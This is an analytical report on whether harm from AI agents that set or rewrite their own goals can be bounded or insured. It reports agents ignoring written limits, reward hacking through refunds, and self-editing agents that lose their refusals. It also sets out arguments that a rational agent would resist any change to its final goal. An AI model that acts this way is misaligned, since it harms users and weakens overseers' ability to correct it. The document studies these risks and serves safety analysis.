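# AI systems that set their own goals: can their risk and value be bounded or priced in advance?

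## Objectives, bounds and prices: the terms of the question

Some AI systems choose, generate or rewrite part of what they are trying to achieve, whereas most software carries out a task fixed by a programmer. Developers now build agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps with little supervision, and some of these agents decide what to work on next. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that produces research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes up the results and reviews its own paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, though the workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions.

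People who deploy, insure or regulate AI systems that set their own goals want to know in advance how much harm and good those systems might do. For an ordinary machine, engineers list the ways it can fail and actuaries count how often each failure happens. Both jobs are harder for an agent that sets some of its own goals, because it may pursue a goal that nobody anticipated. Decision theorists, computer scientists and insurers have worked on parts of this problem, but they do not always mean the same thing by "goal" or "risk".

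### Objectives and optimisers

An objective is whatever a system chooses its actions to bring about. It can be a utility function, a reward or a goal in words, such as "find a cheaper battery material". A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better, and a system that follows one picks the action with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. A reward is a number the system receives as it acts, such as +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, and the system learns to behave in ways that increase the total.

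These forms differ in how completely they specify an objective. A utility function ranks every outcome, including those its designer never considered and might have ranked differently. A sentence leaves some requirements unstated. For example, people who ask for a cheaper battery material don't usually add that it shouldn't be toxic, so the system has to supply that requirement itself.

An optimiser is a system that searches for effective ways to reach an objective. A route planner is an optimiser because it compares many routes and returns the quickest. A simple thermostat switches the heating on below a set temperature without comparing options, so it is not one. Omohundro (2008) defines artificial intelligence in similar terms, as a system that has goals and takes the actions it believes are most likely to meet them. Search makes an optimiser useful because it finds options that the designer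 missed, but this also means that an optimiser can behave in surprising ways even when its objective is fixed.

A self-directed optimiser also sets at least some of its own objectives. How much this matters depends on which ones. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake; *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes final goals as an agent's ultimate objectives. An instrumental goal serves some other goal. An agent whose final goal is a cheaper battery may adopt the instrumental goal of getting more computing time to run simulations, and it will stop seeking computing time once someone gives it the results.

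Most goal-setting by today's research agents looks instrumental. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports on 120 frontier agents that each chose an AI safety project to serve a broad aim set by people. Their choices were as concentrated as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects, compared with about 890 for a weighted random draw. So a self-set objective can be fairly predictable, at least while it serves a final goal that someone else supplied.

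The harder case is an agent that changes its own ultimate purpose. *Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026), an essay on insurance and self-improving AI, separates "compounding", where a system's output makes the system more capable, from "self-authorship", where the system also takes charge of its own direction. Pesce thinks the old fear of self-improving machines was always a fear of the two together. The distinction is useful because a system can become far more capable while people keep control of its goals, and a system of modest ability can rewrite its goals.

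### What a bound promises and what a price buys

Suppose that a firm runs a research agent which picks its own projects. After running costs, the firm expects a benefit of $500,000 a year. It also reckons that there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 million loss, perhaps because the agent corrupts the company's codebase beyond repair. The expected loss is the size of the loss times its chance:

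0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 a year.

Surplus is the expected benefit of running the system minus its expected costs, including harm. Here that is $500,000 − $100,000 = $400,000 a year, so on these figures the firm should run the agent. It should also consider how much losses vary from year to year, because it loses nothing in most years but loses twenty years' worth of benefit in a bad one.

All of these numbers are estimates, meaning best guesses that carry no guarantee. A bound is a guarantee that harm, or its expected amount, will not exceed a stated figure under stated assumptions. If *L* is the loss in a year, a bound on harm has the form *L* ≤ *B* in every case the assumptions allow, and a bound on expected harm has the form E[*L*] ≤ *b*.

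A bound on the maximum loss is stronger than a bound on the expected loss. If the loss can never exceed $10 million, neither can the expected loss, but a bound on the expected loss doesn't cap the actual loss. A 1 percent chance of losing $10 million and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $100,000, but a firm that could survive losing $10 million might well not survive losing $1 billion. A bound on the expected loss does still limit the chance of disaster. By Markov's inequality, if the expected loss is at most $100,000, the chance of losing $10 million or more is at most 1 percent.

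A price is a sum for which someone would accept the risk. In insurance, that price is the premium. Pesce describes it as a payment in advance for bearing a possible loss, set by estimating how often the loss happens and how bad it is. It usually equals the expected loss plus a margin for uncertainty and for the capital the insurer must hold in reserve. For a firm that buys cover, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) holds that automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk.

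It is easy to assume that bounds, estimates and prices come as a set. They don't.

A spending cap can set a bound without a probability. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave frontier agents thousands of dollars in credits for paid AI services, along with computing resources and six days to answer a research question. Both runs used less than half of the credits. The balance limits what an agent can spend from the account, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. But the cap covers only that account, and it holds because the account enforces it. A limit that exists only as an instruction is not a bound. The same agents ignored explicit written rules about how long to explore and how long their papers could be.

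Insurance policies also contain caps, but these limit the insurer's loss. In the contract that Xu and colleagues model, the insurer pays for harm above a deductible *D* and only up to a limit *C*. With no deductible and a limit of $2 million, the insurer pays $2 million of the firm's $10 million loss. The insurer knew in advance the most it could lose on that policy, without having to estimate any probabilities. The firm had no such assurance, and either it or whoever the agent harmed bears the other $8 million.

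The opposite case, a probability without a cap, is routine in risk modelling. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model in which a random number of harmful events occurs and each event has a random size:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* = *N*(*t*) is the number of events up to time *t*.

In the simplest version, the sizes follow an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling because every size, however large, has some positive probability. If the average event costs $10 million, the chance that a given event costs more than $50 million is about 0.7 percent, and the chance that it costs more than $100 million is about 0.005 percent.

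A price can also exist without a sound estimate. Two parties may agree on a sum from a hunch, and the price is real even if it is a bad one. Or there may be estimates but no one willing to sell insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is optimistic about insuring nearly every kind of AI agent risk except catastrophes caused by frontier agents. It regards these as almost uninsurable in conventional private markets because the losses would be so large and so correlated. The firm's $10 million loss is far smaller than such losses.

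*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a system that separates price from guarantee. Every agent action with an outside effect, such as issuing a refund or changing a database, carries a toll that reflects its risk compared with a safe default action. The software allows the action only if the toll fits within what remains of a fixed reserve. The toll is the price, and the guarantee is the separate claim that the reserve covers the tolls along whatever path the agent takes.

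### Known odds, unknown odds and what nobody thought of

The economist Frank Knight would have wanted to know where the firm got its 1 percent before using it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) pointed out that bursting bottles pose no real hazard to a champagne business. A nearly constant share of the bottles bursts, so the producer treats the loss as a fixed cost and passes it on to the customer. Fire insurance likewise turns possible losses on buildings into a fixed cost by grouping many owners together. Knight contrasted these cases with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can make calculations, but his situation is so nearly unique that there is no set of similar cases from which to work out the odds. Knight called the measurable kind of case "risk" and the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty".

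If thousands of firms had run the same kind of agent on the same kind of work, and one in a hundred had lost about $10 million each year, the 1 percent would be a risk in Knight's sense. A pool of 1,000 such firms would expect ten losses a year. If the failures were independent, the actual number would usually fall between about four and sixteen, and each firm could pay a steady annual premium not far above $100,000 to cover its small chance of a ruinous loss. When an agent picks its own projects, the firms can no longer be grouped this way, because last year's projects may be a poor guide to this year's, and the 1 percent looks much more like the manufacturer's guess.

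A reasonable reply is that people can put odds on anything they can describe, if only by asking themselves what bets they would take. Knight conceded much of this. He accepted that the manufacturer makes an estimate and even judges how good it is, and he thought that for a single isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measured or guessed. That seems right for the firm deciding whether to switch the agent on, but much less so for anyone who has to promise something based on those odds. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies priced for a guessed 1 percent loss rate, when the true rate is 5 percent, has collected enough for ten losses and must pay for about fifty.

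Both risk and uncertainty assume that somebody has thought of the event. Unawareness means not having thought of it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, adds it to Knight's scheme as a third condition and gives an example. Shares in a company stand at $100. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, but has never thought of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. The buyer knows only of the innovation. If each gives even odds to the event they know about, the owner values a share at $90 and the buyer values it at $110. Someone aware of both events would, at the same odds, value it at $100. Neither the owner nor the buyer has made a mistake with probabilities, so more careful arithmetic would not help. Unawareness can make a valuation too low or too high.

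Being unaware of an event is different from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who gives the lawsuit no chance is certain that it will not happen and would bet accordingly, whereas someone who has never thought of it has no view either way. Schipper formalises this by having neither the event nor its negation affect the unaware person's choices. Knight had noticed the phenomenon, and acknowledged in passing that some occurrences are "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Carpenter and colleagues consider it the central difficulty with frontier AI, because analysts cannot list the relevant harms and so cannot assign probabilities to them.

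### The research agent and the goal nobody listed

Now suppose the firm's agent can adopt an unanticipated goal, meaning one its designers did not consider and so gave no probability. What happens to the $400,000?

Write *q* for the chance that the agent adopts such a goal in a given year, and *V* for the average surplus in a year when it does. In other years the old figures stand. The surplus becomes

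(1 − *q*) × $400,000 + *q* × *V*.

If the unlisted goal would cost the firm $10 million on average, the surplus disappears once *q* reaches about 3.8 percent. The threshold falls to 0.4 percent if the average cost is $100 million, and to 0.04 percent if it is $1 billion. If the cost has no ceiling, the firm cannot call any *q* above zero safely small. *V* might also be positive. The agent could abandon batteries for something worth $5 million a year, and a 1 percent chance of that change would raise the surplus to $446,000.

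The firm has neither of the numbers the formula needs, though it may be able to estimate *q* roughly. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, argues that people who cannot give odds for particular unknown things can still give odds that something new will turn up, for instance from how often novelties have appeared so far. *V* is harder to estimate because it is an average over outcomes that nobody has described, and the firm cannot work out how expensive surprises are from a good forecast of how often they occur.

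A bound would help a great deal here. If the firm could guarantee that it would never lose more than $10 million in a year, including running costs, whatever goal the agent took up, it would know how bad its worst year could be without knowing *q* or *V*. If it also trusted an estimate of 1 percent for *q*, it could say that the surplus is at least $296,000. But it is unclear whether anyone can honestly give such a guarantee, and the $10 million loss in the original example was only an estimate.

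Existing pricing methods tend not to cover agents that set their own goals. Xu and colleagues price agents that work in a defined role, with limited permissions and a record of comparable past work, and explicitly exclude agents that create new goals during deployment. They would have insurers wait to cover those agents until there are narrower roles, explicit caps or public arrangements for carrying the risk. Pesce raises a different concern, that a premium prices an agent's compliance with a specification but never the worth of the specification, so an agent that faithfully pursues a bad goal could be fully insured.

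The question therefore has two parts. Can anyone guarantee a limit on the harm, or the expected harm, from a system that may adopt a goal nobody listed, and under what assumptions? And can anyone put a price on the benefit and harm together at which an informed party would agree to bear the risk?

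## How a system comes to have goals of its own

There are four ways the firm's research agent could end up with a goal that nobody gave it. It could pick a subgoal while working on the battery problem. It could invent practice tasks to improve its own skills. Its training could leave it pursuing something slightly different from what its developers rewarded. Or it could edit its own memory, tools, code or weights (the numbers in a neural network that determine its behavior) and end up with a different goal. All four can happen in one system at once, but people have much more influence over the result in some cases than in others.

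### Subgoals under a given task

Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model usually works in a loop in which it writes a plan, takes an action such as running code, reads the result and plans again. Each new plan can include a subgoal that the user never mentioned.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) give a small example in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. They asked an agent which prompt template it used, meaning the standing instructions for how the model should behave. The agent listed the files in its folder. It then opened the main program, though nobody had told it to, and found the name of the template file there.

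A subgoal like this is an instrumental goal, so the task constrains it, but only loosely, because a task rarely specifies how it should be done. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a simulated island and, in one test, told each agent to build as many five-block towers as it could in an hour. The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. Of the thirteen agents that already had thirty hours' experience of the island, eight used this to build more than two towers, and one of them built sixteen.

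The researchers had planted the rock trick on purpose, but six of the agents also found a trick that the researchers didn't know their simulator allowed. To get a block onto the island's highest platform, these agents threw it in mid-jump so that it picked up the speed of the jump. So even when people fix the final goal, an agent can adopt subgoals that nobody listed, and some of those could be harmful.

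### Goals that a system generates in order to learn

Some learning systems need more goals than people have written for them. Researchers call a system autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") if it sets its own goals and learns by pursuing them.

Suppose a robot arm can push a cube around a table. Its goal space is the set of goals it can represent, here every position (*x*, *y*) on the table. Its goal sampler is the rule that picks the next goal from that space. Its self-reward is a function that scores the result, for example 1 if the cube ends up within a centimetre of the chosen position and 0 otherwise. The arm picks a position, tries to push the cube there, scores itself, adjusts its behaviour to make successful movements more likely, and picks again.

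The sampler can pick at random, but then the arm wastes time on positions it has mastered and positions it cannot reach. A common remedy is to favour goals on which it is improving. If *p*₁(*g*) is the arm's earlier success rate on goal *g* and *p*₂(*g*) is its recent one, its learning progress is

*LP*(*g*) = |*p*₂(*g*) − *p*₁(*g*)|.

A position whose success rate has risen from 20 to 45 percent scores 0.25, while one stuck at 0 or 95 percent scores zero. Rewarding improvement grew out of earlier work on artificial curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces that history. Early systems earned reward for surprise, which led to the "noisy TV problem". A screen of random static is always surprising, so an agent may never leave it. Rewarding improvement avoids this problem because no agent gets better at predicting static.

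Nobody can predict which position the arm will choose next, but every position it could choose was in the goal space before it started, so an engineer could rule out the corner of the table where someone keeps a glass. This is much harder when goals are programs or sentences, because the goal space then contains almost anything the language can express.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a language model write its own programming exercises. This is a form of self-play, in which a system improves by setting problems for itself or competing against itself. It works as follows:

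1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A code interpreter runs the program. It rejects the exercise if the program crashes or gives inconsistent results, and otherwise records the output.
3. The same model tries to solve an exercise with a piece missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of what it does.
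4. The interpreter checks the answer, and training adjusts the model's weights for both writing and solving.

The solver earns reward for a correct answer. The reward for writing an exercise depends on *s*, the share of attempts at it that succeed:

reward = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 if *s* is 0 or 1.

The reward is 0.875 for an exercise that the model solves once in eight attempts, 0.125 for one that it solves seven times, and zero for one that it never solves. The model therefore drifts towards exercises that it can only just solve. A reward for learning progress would lead it to roughly the same exercises.

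Absolute Zero sets its own training exercises, but people supplied its final objective. They also chose the programming language, the reward rule and the interpreter used for the final check on every answer. The system also had an unwelcome side effect on safety, which this report discusses below with the other systems that change themselves.

### Agents left without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six general-purpose models from four companies, running each three times without a task. The robot arm and Absolute Zero provide little evidence about how such agents would behave in that situation. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could store notes and send messages to a human operator, but it could not act on anything else. Each run lasted ten cycles, with the agent's output from one cycle fed back as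 input to the next.

All 18 agents found something to do. Seven ran projects. One of these, using OpenAI's o3 model, decided to study ant colonies and devised an ant-inspired search algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark bad routes. It then wrote a simulation that it had no way to run, and found four bugs by reading the code. Four other agents ran experiments on themselves, such as trying to predict their own next action, which they got wrong. The remaining seven wrote philosophy about their own nature.

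The agents' behavior depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 showed each of the three patterns once. If the runs had fallen into these patterns at random, three or more of the six models would have stuck to a single pattern only about 2 percent of the time. Some of this consistency may come from the settings, because Szeider ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and the operator's replies changed the direction of some runs.

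Given this result, an insurer could reasonably bet that an idle o3 agent will start a project. But it could not have guessed that the project would involve negative pheromones, and the size of a loss depends on the particular project.

Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session. This is only mildly reassuring, because zero cases in 18 runs is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about 15 percent, even if the runs were fully independent.

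Cloos and colleagues gave their agents more time and a simulated body. They ran thirteen copies of a Claude Opus 4.7 agent on the island for thirty hours each. The agent could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw objects. A program opened each session with the word "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour the island reset and a new session began, so only the files the agent had written carried over.

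All thirteen agents started with identical files on identical islands, but they set themselves different goals. They built towers, climbed hills, bowled the rock at blocks and drew pictures on the ground. One attempted a "Grand Slam", placing a cube on each of the island's eleven flat-topped hills in one session. Another recorded a run of fifty juggling cycles, then checked the timings and found that the cube had never really left its grasp. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Agent 12 drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, consulting a list of earlier shapes to avoid repeats.

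The persona given to the agents does not seem to explain most of their behaviour. A file in each workspace described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, but when Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file and with a much shorter prompt, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Changing the model made more difference. Five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, all with the "curious" file, did far fewer kinds of thing. Groups of five are small, however, and even the agents with the shorter prompt kept the memory files that invite an agent to record what it learns.

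The agents were also more capable after their thirty hours. When the researchers later told them to get as many objects as possible onto the highest platform, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for fresh copies. An assessment of an agent's abilities on its first day would have been out of date by the second, even though nobody had trained it for anything.

Nachkov and colleagues built an agent on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and its goals were less surprising. When they told it to propose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. They attribute this to training data, where such exercises are common. The agent also repeated tasks when it had not recorded that it had done them.

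Agents that can do anything they like are hard to compare with each other, and harder to compare with people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a much narrower setting, a potion-brewing game that 175 people had already played. On each turn, the player chooses one of six potions to aim for, picks two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe worked. After a short practice, the player gets 144 free turns, then a surprise test on the six potions and two new ones. The human players earned nothing extra for learning recipes. Five models each played 50 games.

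People tended to work out the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in rotation. They succeeded on 40 percent of their free turns and on 64 percent of the test questions about the same six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people on the free turns, but their scores fell sharply on the test because they had mostly found something that worked and kept making it. GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured the easier potions more than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much more like people and got nearly perfect scores on the six familiar potions. Copies of the same model varied far less than people did.

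Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition a sign of "reward hacking", in which a system exploits whatever earns good feedback. That may be a little harsh, because no player knew that a test was coming, and a player who thinks the point of the game is to succeed does well by repeating whatever is sure to succeed. GPT-5 was also running with minimal reasoning effort, and its drop in the test was somewhat smaller when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

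The lack of variety matters more for insurance, because pooling risk relies on failures being independent. If 1,000 copies of one model tend to choose the same goal, they may well fail together. Fantl's research agents also tended to make similar choices, which suggests the same risk.

### An objective that training leaves behind

In the cases so far, somebody has asked the system for a goal or left room for one. A system can also acquire a different objective from the one its developers believe they are training it to pursue. Training adjusts a network's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. If two objectives lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either one.

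*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. The intended reward was for touching the coin, but during training the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. A reward for reaching that end would have been identical in every training level, so an agent that learned to run right earned exactly as much as one that learned to find coins.

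The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's skills carry over to a new situation but its intended objective does not. An agent that had lost its skills as well would be less worrying, because it wouldn't be effective at anything.

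*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) describes how training, which searches for weights that earn a high reward, might produce a network that is itself an optimiser. Such a network would search over possible actions for ones that do well by some internal objective. That objective has to agree with the reward only in the situations that training covered, so the two may differ elsewhere. The usual comparison is with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who enjoy sex even when they use contraception to avoid having children.

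An agent with a simple habit of running right would behave the same way as the CoinRun agent without comparing any options, so the CoinRun result is not evidence of learned optimisation. A system that searches for ways to reach the wrong objective could do more harm, because it may find some very effective ones, whereas a habit tends to fail in the same way each time.

In both cases, more testing under the training conditions will not reveal the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. But a firm cannot make this kind of change if it doesn't know which difference matters.

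### Systems that edit themselves

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) divides self-modification into steps. The agent acts, receives feedback and proposes a change to itself, δ, such as a new note in its memory. An evaluator scores the change for usefulness, *û*(δ), and a separate condition, *c*(δ), covers safety and permission. The agent then adopts a change or stays as it is, and its next version works with whatever the last one stored. If the selection omits a relevant constraint, the agent can keep a change that was safe in the setting where it arose but is unsafe in another.

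An agent's goals can change as it gains new memories, while new tools mostly change its abilities. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its past cases, and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

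Nobody had changed the agent's weights or told it to chase ratings. But its choices now favored the rating over the business, much as the CoinRun agent's choices favored running right over getting the coin. The suddenness of the change also makes it hard to estimate risk from a track record, since fifty rounds without trouble would have looked like good evidence of safety.

Shao and colleagues then wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. Agents given these histories gave unsafe answers about 72 percent of the time on average. One medical agent, whose history favoured reassurance, told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Without the histories, no model gave an unsafe answer. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the 72 percent measures how easily memory can mislead an agent, and an insurer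 could not use it as a failure rate.

A false note can also narrow an agent's goals. On the island, Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and added "Climbing is a dead end". It never stood on a raised platform in thirty hours, although jumping worked and other agents climbed repeatedly. The note probably helps explain why Agent 12 spent most of its time drawing on the ground.

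Shao and colleagues also compared agents before and after other kinds of self-revision. One of these agents, SEAgent, operates a computer through its screen and retrains itself on tasks it builds around its recent failures. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, reports how much SEAgent's rate of completing unsafe actions changed on RiOSWorld, a safety test for such agents.

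| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | Refused harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory of a coding agent | Carried out harmful coding requests | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow of a group of coding agents | Refused harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow of a group of coding agents | Carried out harmful coding requests | 54.4% | 83.1% |
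| Weights of SEAgent | Completed unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |

The workflow result is the oddest of these, because the new workflow looked harmless. The agents made three attempts at a problem and then combined them, favoring the more detailed solution. When the request is to write malicious code, that solution is also the more dangerous one. After SEAgent retrained itself, its unsafe completions rose by 15.8 percentage points, or two-fifths of the starting rate. In the examples that Shao and colleagues describe, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites, as it had before.

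Absolute Zero's models became less safe too. Shao and colleagues trained two of them for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and found that their safety gradually declined. They stress that models can become less safe even when their self-written exercises contain nothing harmful. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its starting level.

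Self-direction may not explain all of this loss of safety. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety even when people choose the material. Comparing a system with its earlier self therefore cannot separate the effect of self-direction from the effect of further training. A better test of Absolute Zero would be to train a second copy on exercises written by people, for the same number of steps, and see whether it became just as unsafe.

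Das and colleagues used paired agents but did not change the weights. Only one of the two could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. Both worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, and financial and health records. The agent that could revise itself did a series of ordinary tasks and made changes in response to feedback. The researchers then stopped it from making further changes and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete safely. In one illustration, the agent adopted a rule because it helped with an early task. The rule later led it to disclose access information that a new task did not require, while the other agent withheld the information.

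The experiment covered 48 sequences of tasks and three models. The self-editing agents completed more tasks than their twins in every comparison but one. They also had safety failures in every comparison, while the twins had none. But the researchers selected safety tests that the twin passed, then used an automated search that reworded the tasks to find versions the self-editing agent failed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that self-editing can cause safety failures, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

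Tools bring a simpler risk, because they can let an agent do more damage while pursuing the goals it already has. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool written for the first task might cause a security problem in the second. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. Agents were also poor at spotting malicious code hidden in software from the internet. The best of six models refused only 7.28 percent of the infected projects, though it refused 69 percent when prompted to check for safety.

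### When someone says "choose a goal"

An agent told to "choose a goal" both follows an order and sets its own objective, but at different levels. The person gives it the objective of having a goal, and the agent chooses which goal to have.

Two checks can help show how much the agent contributes to its goals. The first gives different models the same instruction, so any difference in the goals must come from the model or from chance. When Szeider did this, the same prompt led to ant algorithms with one model and philosophy with another. The second changes the instruction but keeps the model, and goals that stay the same depend little on the wording. When Cloos and colleagues removed the "curious" file, the range of activities hardly changed. By contrast, Nachkov and colleagues found that the small Qwen model's tasks were very sensitive to the prompt. The agent did not even look around its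 folder unless the prompt encouraged it. Setting one's own goals is therefore a matter of degree, and the more capable model seems to have done more of it.

Other cases fit the definition only partly. A player in the potion game chooses a goal from a menu of six. The choice is the player's own, but all six goals were anticipated, and anyone worried about harm could inspect them. The same goes for a robot arm that picks positions at random.

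The CoinRun agent is harder to classify because its objective of running right came from training, and neither the developers nor the agent chose it. The objective counts as self-set only if the learning process counts as part of the system. For forecasting harm, the learning process probably should count, because the developers have to predict an objective that they didn't write.

An agent can also change itself without setting any goals. Jiang calls an agent "self-evolving" if it supplies at least one of three parts of its own learning loop: the choice of goals, the feedback, or the updates. An agent that rewrites its own tools meets that definition even if people supply every goal. An update can still shift its aims by accident, as happened with the refunds.

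Amayuelas and colleagues think that people still set the goals of AI systems in the sense that matters most, by choosing the problem and the measure of success. They accept that research systems such as The AI Scientist choose their own subgoals, including which candidate to look at next, but the problem and the measure stay fixed while the system works. A fully open-ended system, in their view, would propose its own problems or measures of success and refine them as it learned. The closest example they find is AutoDiscovery, which picks its own questions without a research goal, but only within datasets that people provide. They also argue that a language model in use is a fixed function from text to predictions. Experience changes the input text but not the function, so they regard what looks like curiosity as only sampling.

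Cloos and colleagues read their results very differently. People built the island, but nobody supplied a task or a measure of success, and the agents invented both, including the stricter rules for juggling. The agents also retained what they learned without any change to their weights. Erasing every mention of the mid-jump throw from one agent's files raised the time it needed to land a block on the highest platform from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. Some of the exploring looked deliberate. After noticing that a throw made while jumping went unusually far, an agent predicted that a throw made while falling would go less far, tested this and was right. Amayuelas and colleagues would probably reply that one episode doesn't show that the agent generally picks its actions for what it expects to learn, which is what they mean by curiosity.

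Much of this disagreement is about which systems should be called "curious", but a system can be dangerous without being curious. Even a fixed function can produce a goal that nobody listed. If the system were fixed in every relevant way, an insurer could at least run it many times and count the outcomes, but an agent that keeps notes changes its own input each time it writes one.

A frame matters only for what it rules out. The island ruled some things out because the agents could not leave it. A frame made only of words may rule out very little. Nachkov and colleagues point out that a prompt still constrains an agent's goals even when it is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". That is true, but it is hard to name a harm that this prompt would exclude.

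## Would a rational agent change its own final goal?

In current agents, goals can shift without the agent considering the change. The customer-service agent, for example, gradually began to pursue high ratings as its notes accumulated. A more capable agent might foresee such a change and be able to prevent it. According to a well-known argument, it would prevent the change, because an agent that gives up its goal is less likely to achieve it.

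If the argument is right, forecasting becomes easier. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a highly intelligent machine would aim at. If its designers managed to give it a stable goal, it will pursue that goal. If it was made by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives. And even if nobody knows its final goal, it will probably seek things that help with almost any goal, such as more resources. The first method works only if the goal doesn't change. For the firm with the battery agent, stability would mean that the chance of an unlisted final goal depends on how the agent starts out and does not arise again each year.

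### The argument for keeping a goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One of these is a tendency to protect their goals. Bostrom calls it "goal-content integrity". The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future, such as winning as many games of chess as possible.
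2. It chooses between actions by how well each one serves the goal it has now.
3. Changing its goal is one of the available actions, and the agent can foresee the results.
4. If it changes its goal, its future self will work towards something else, and the present goal will probably suffer.
5. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its goal and to stop anyone else from changing it.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later treatment of the same idea, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The argument covers only final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns, so the battery agent could switch from one line of research to another without any conflict.

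In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the argument, Omohundro argues that AI systems can be expected to have a clear final goal because circular preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. Other agents can also exploit such preferences for profit. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would therefore have a reason to make its preferences consistent, and Omohundro thinks it would end up with an explicit utility function.

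Bostrom is more cautious on this point. An agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit it loses little by being slightly inconsistent, and saves the effort of correcting itself. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", since it suggests an urge. People usually have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive. The argument gives the agent a reason of this sort, which other reasons can outweigh.

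Both list exceptions. An agent might save storage space by deleting the part of its utility function that covers situations it never expects to meet. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. The more important exceptions involve other agents. If an agent would gain from a deal but its partner doubts that it will keep its word, the agent could make honouring the deal a final goal. If it can prove that it has done so, the partner has less reason to worry. Similarly, an agent could deter attackers by coming to value retaliation for its own sake, even when retaliating leaves it worse off.

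An agent may also trade away part of its goal under pressure. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* describes a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that accepts partial changes to its goals to avoid destruction. So even on the view most favourable to stability, goals are most likely to change when an agent bargains with others or loses to them. A forecaster would also badly want to know the agent's goals in those situations.

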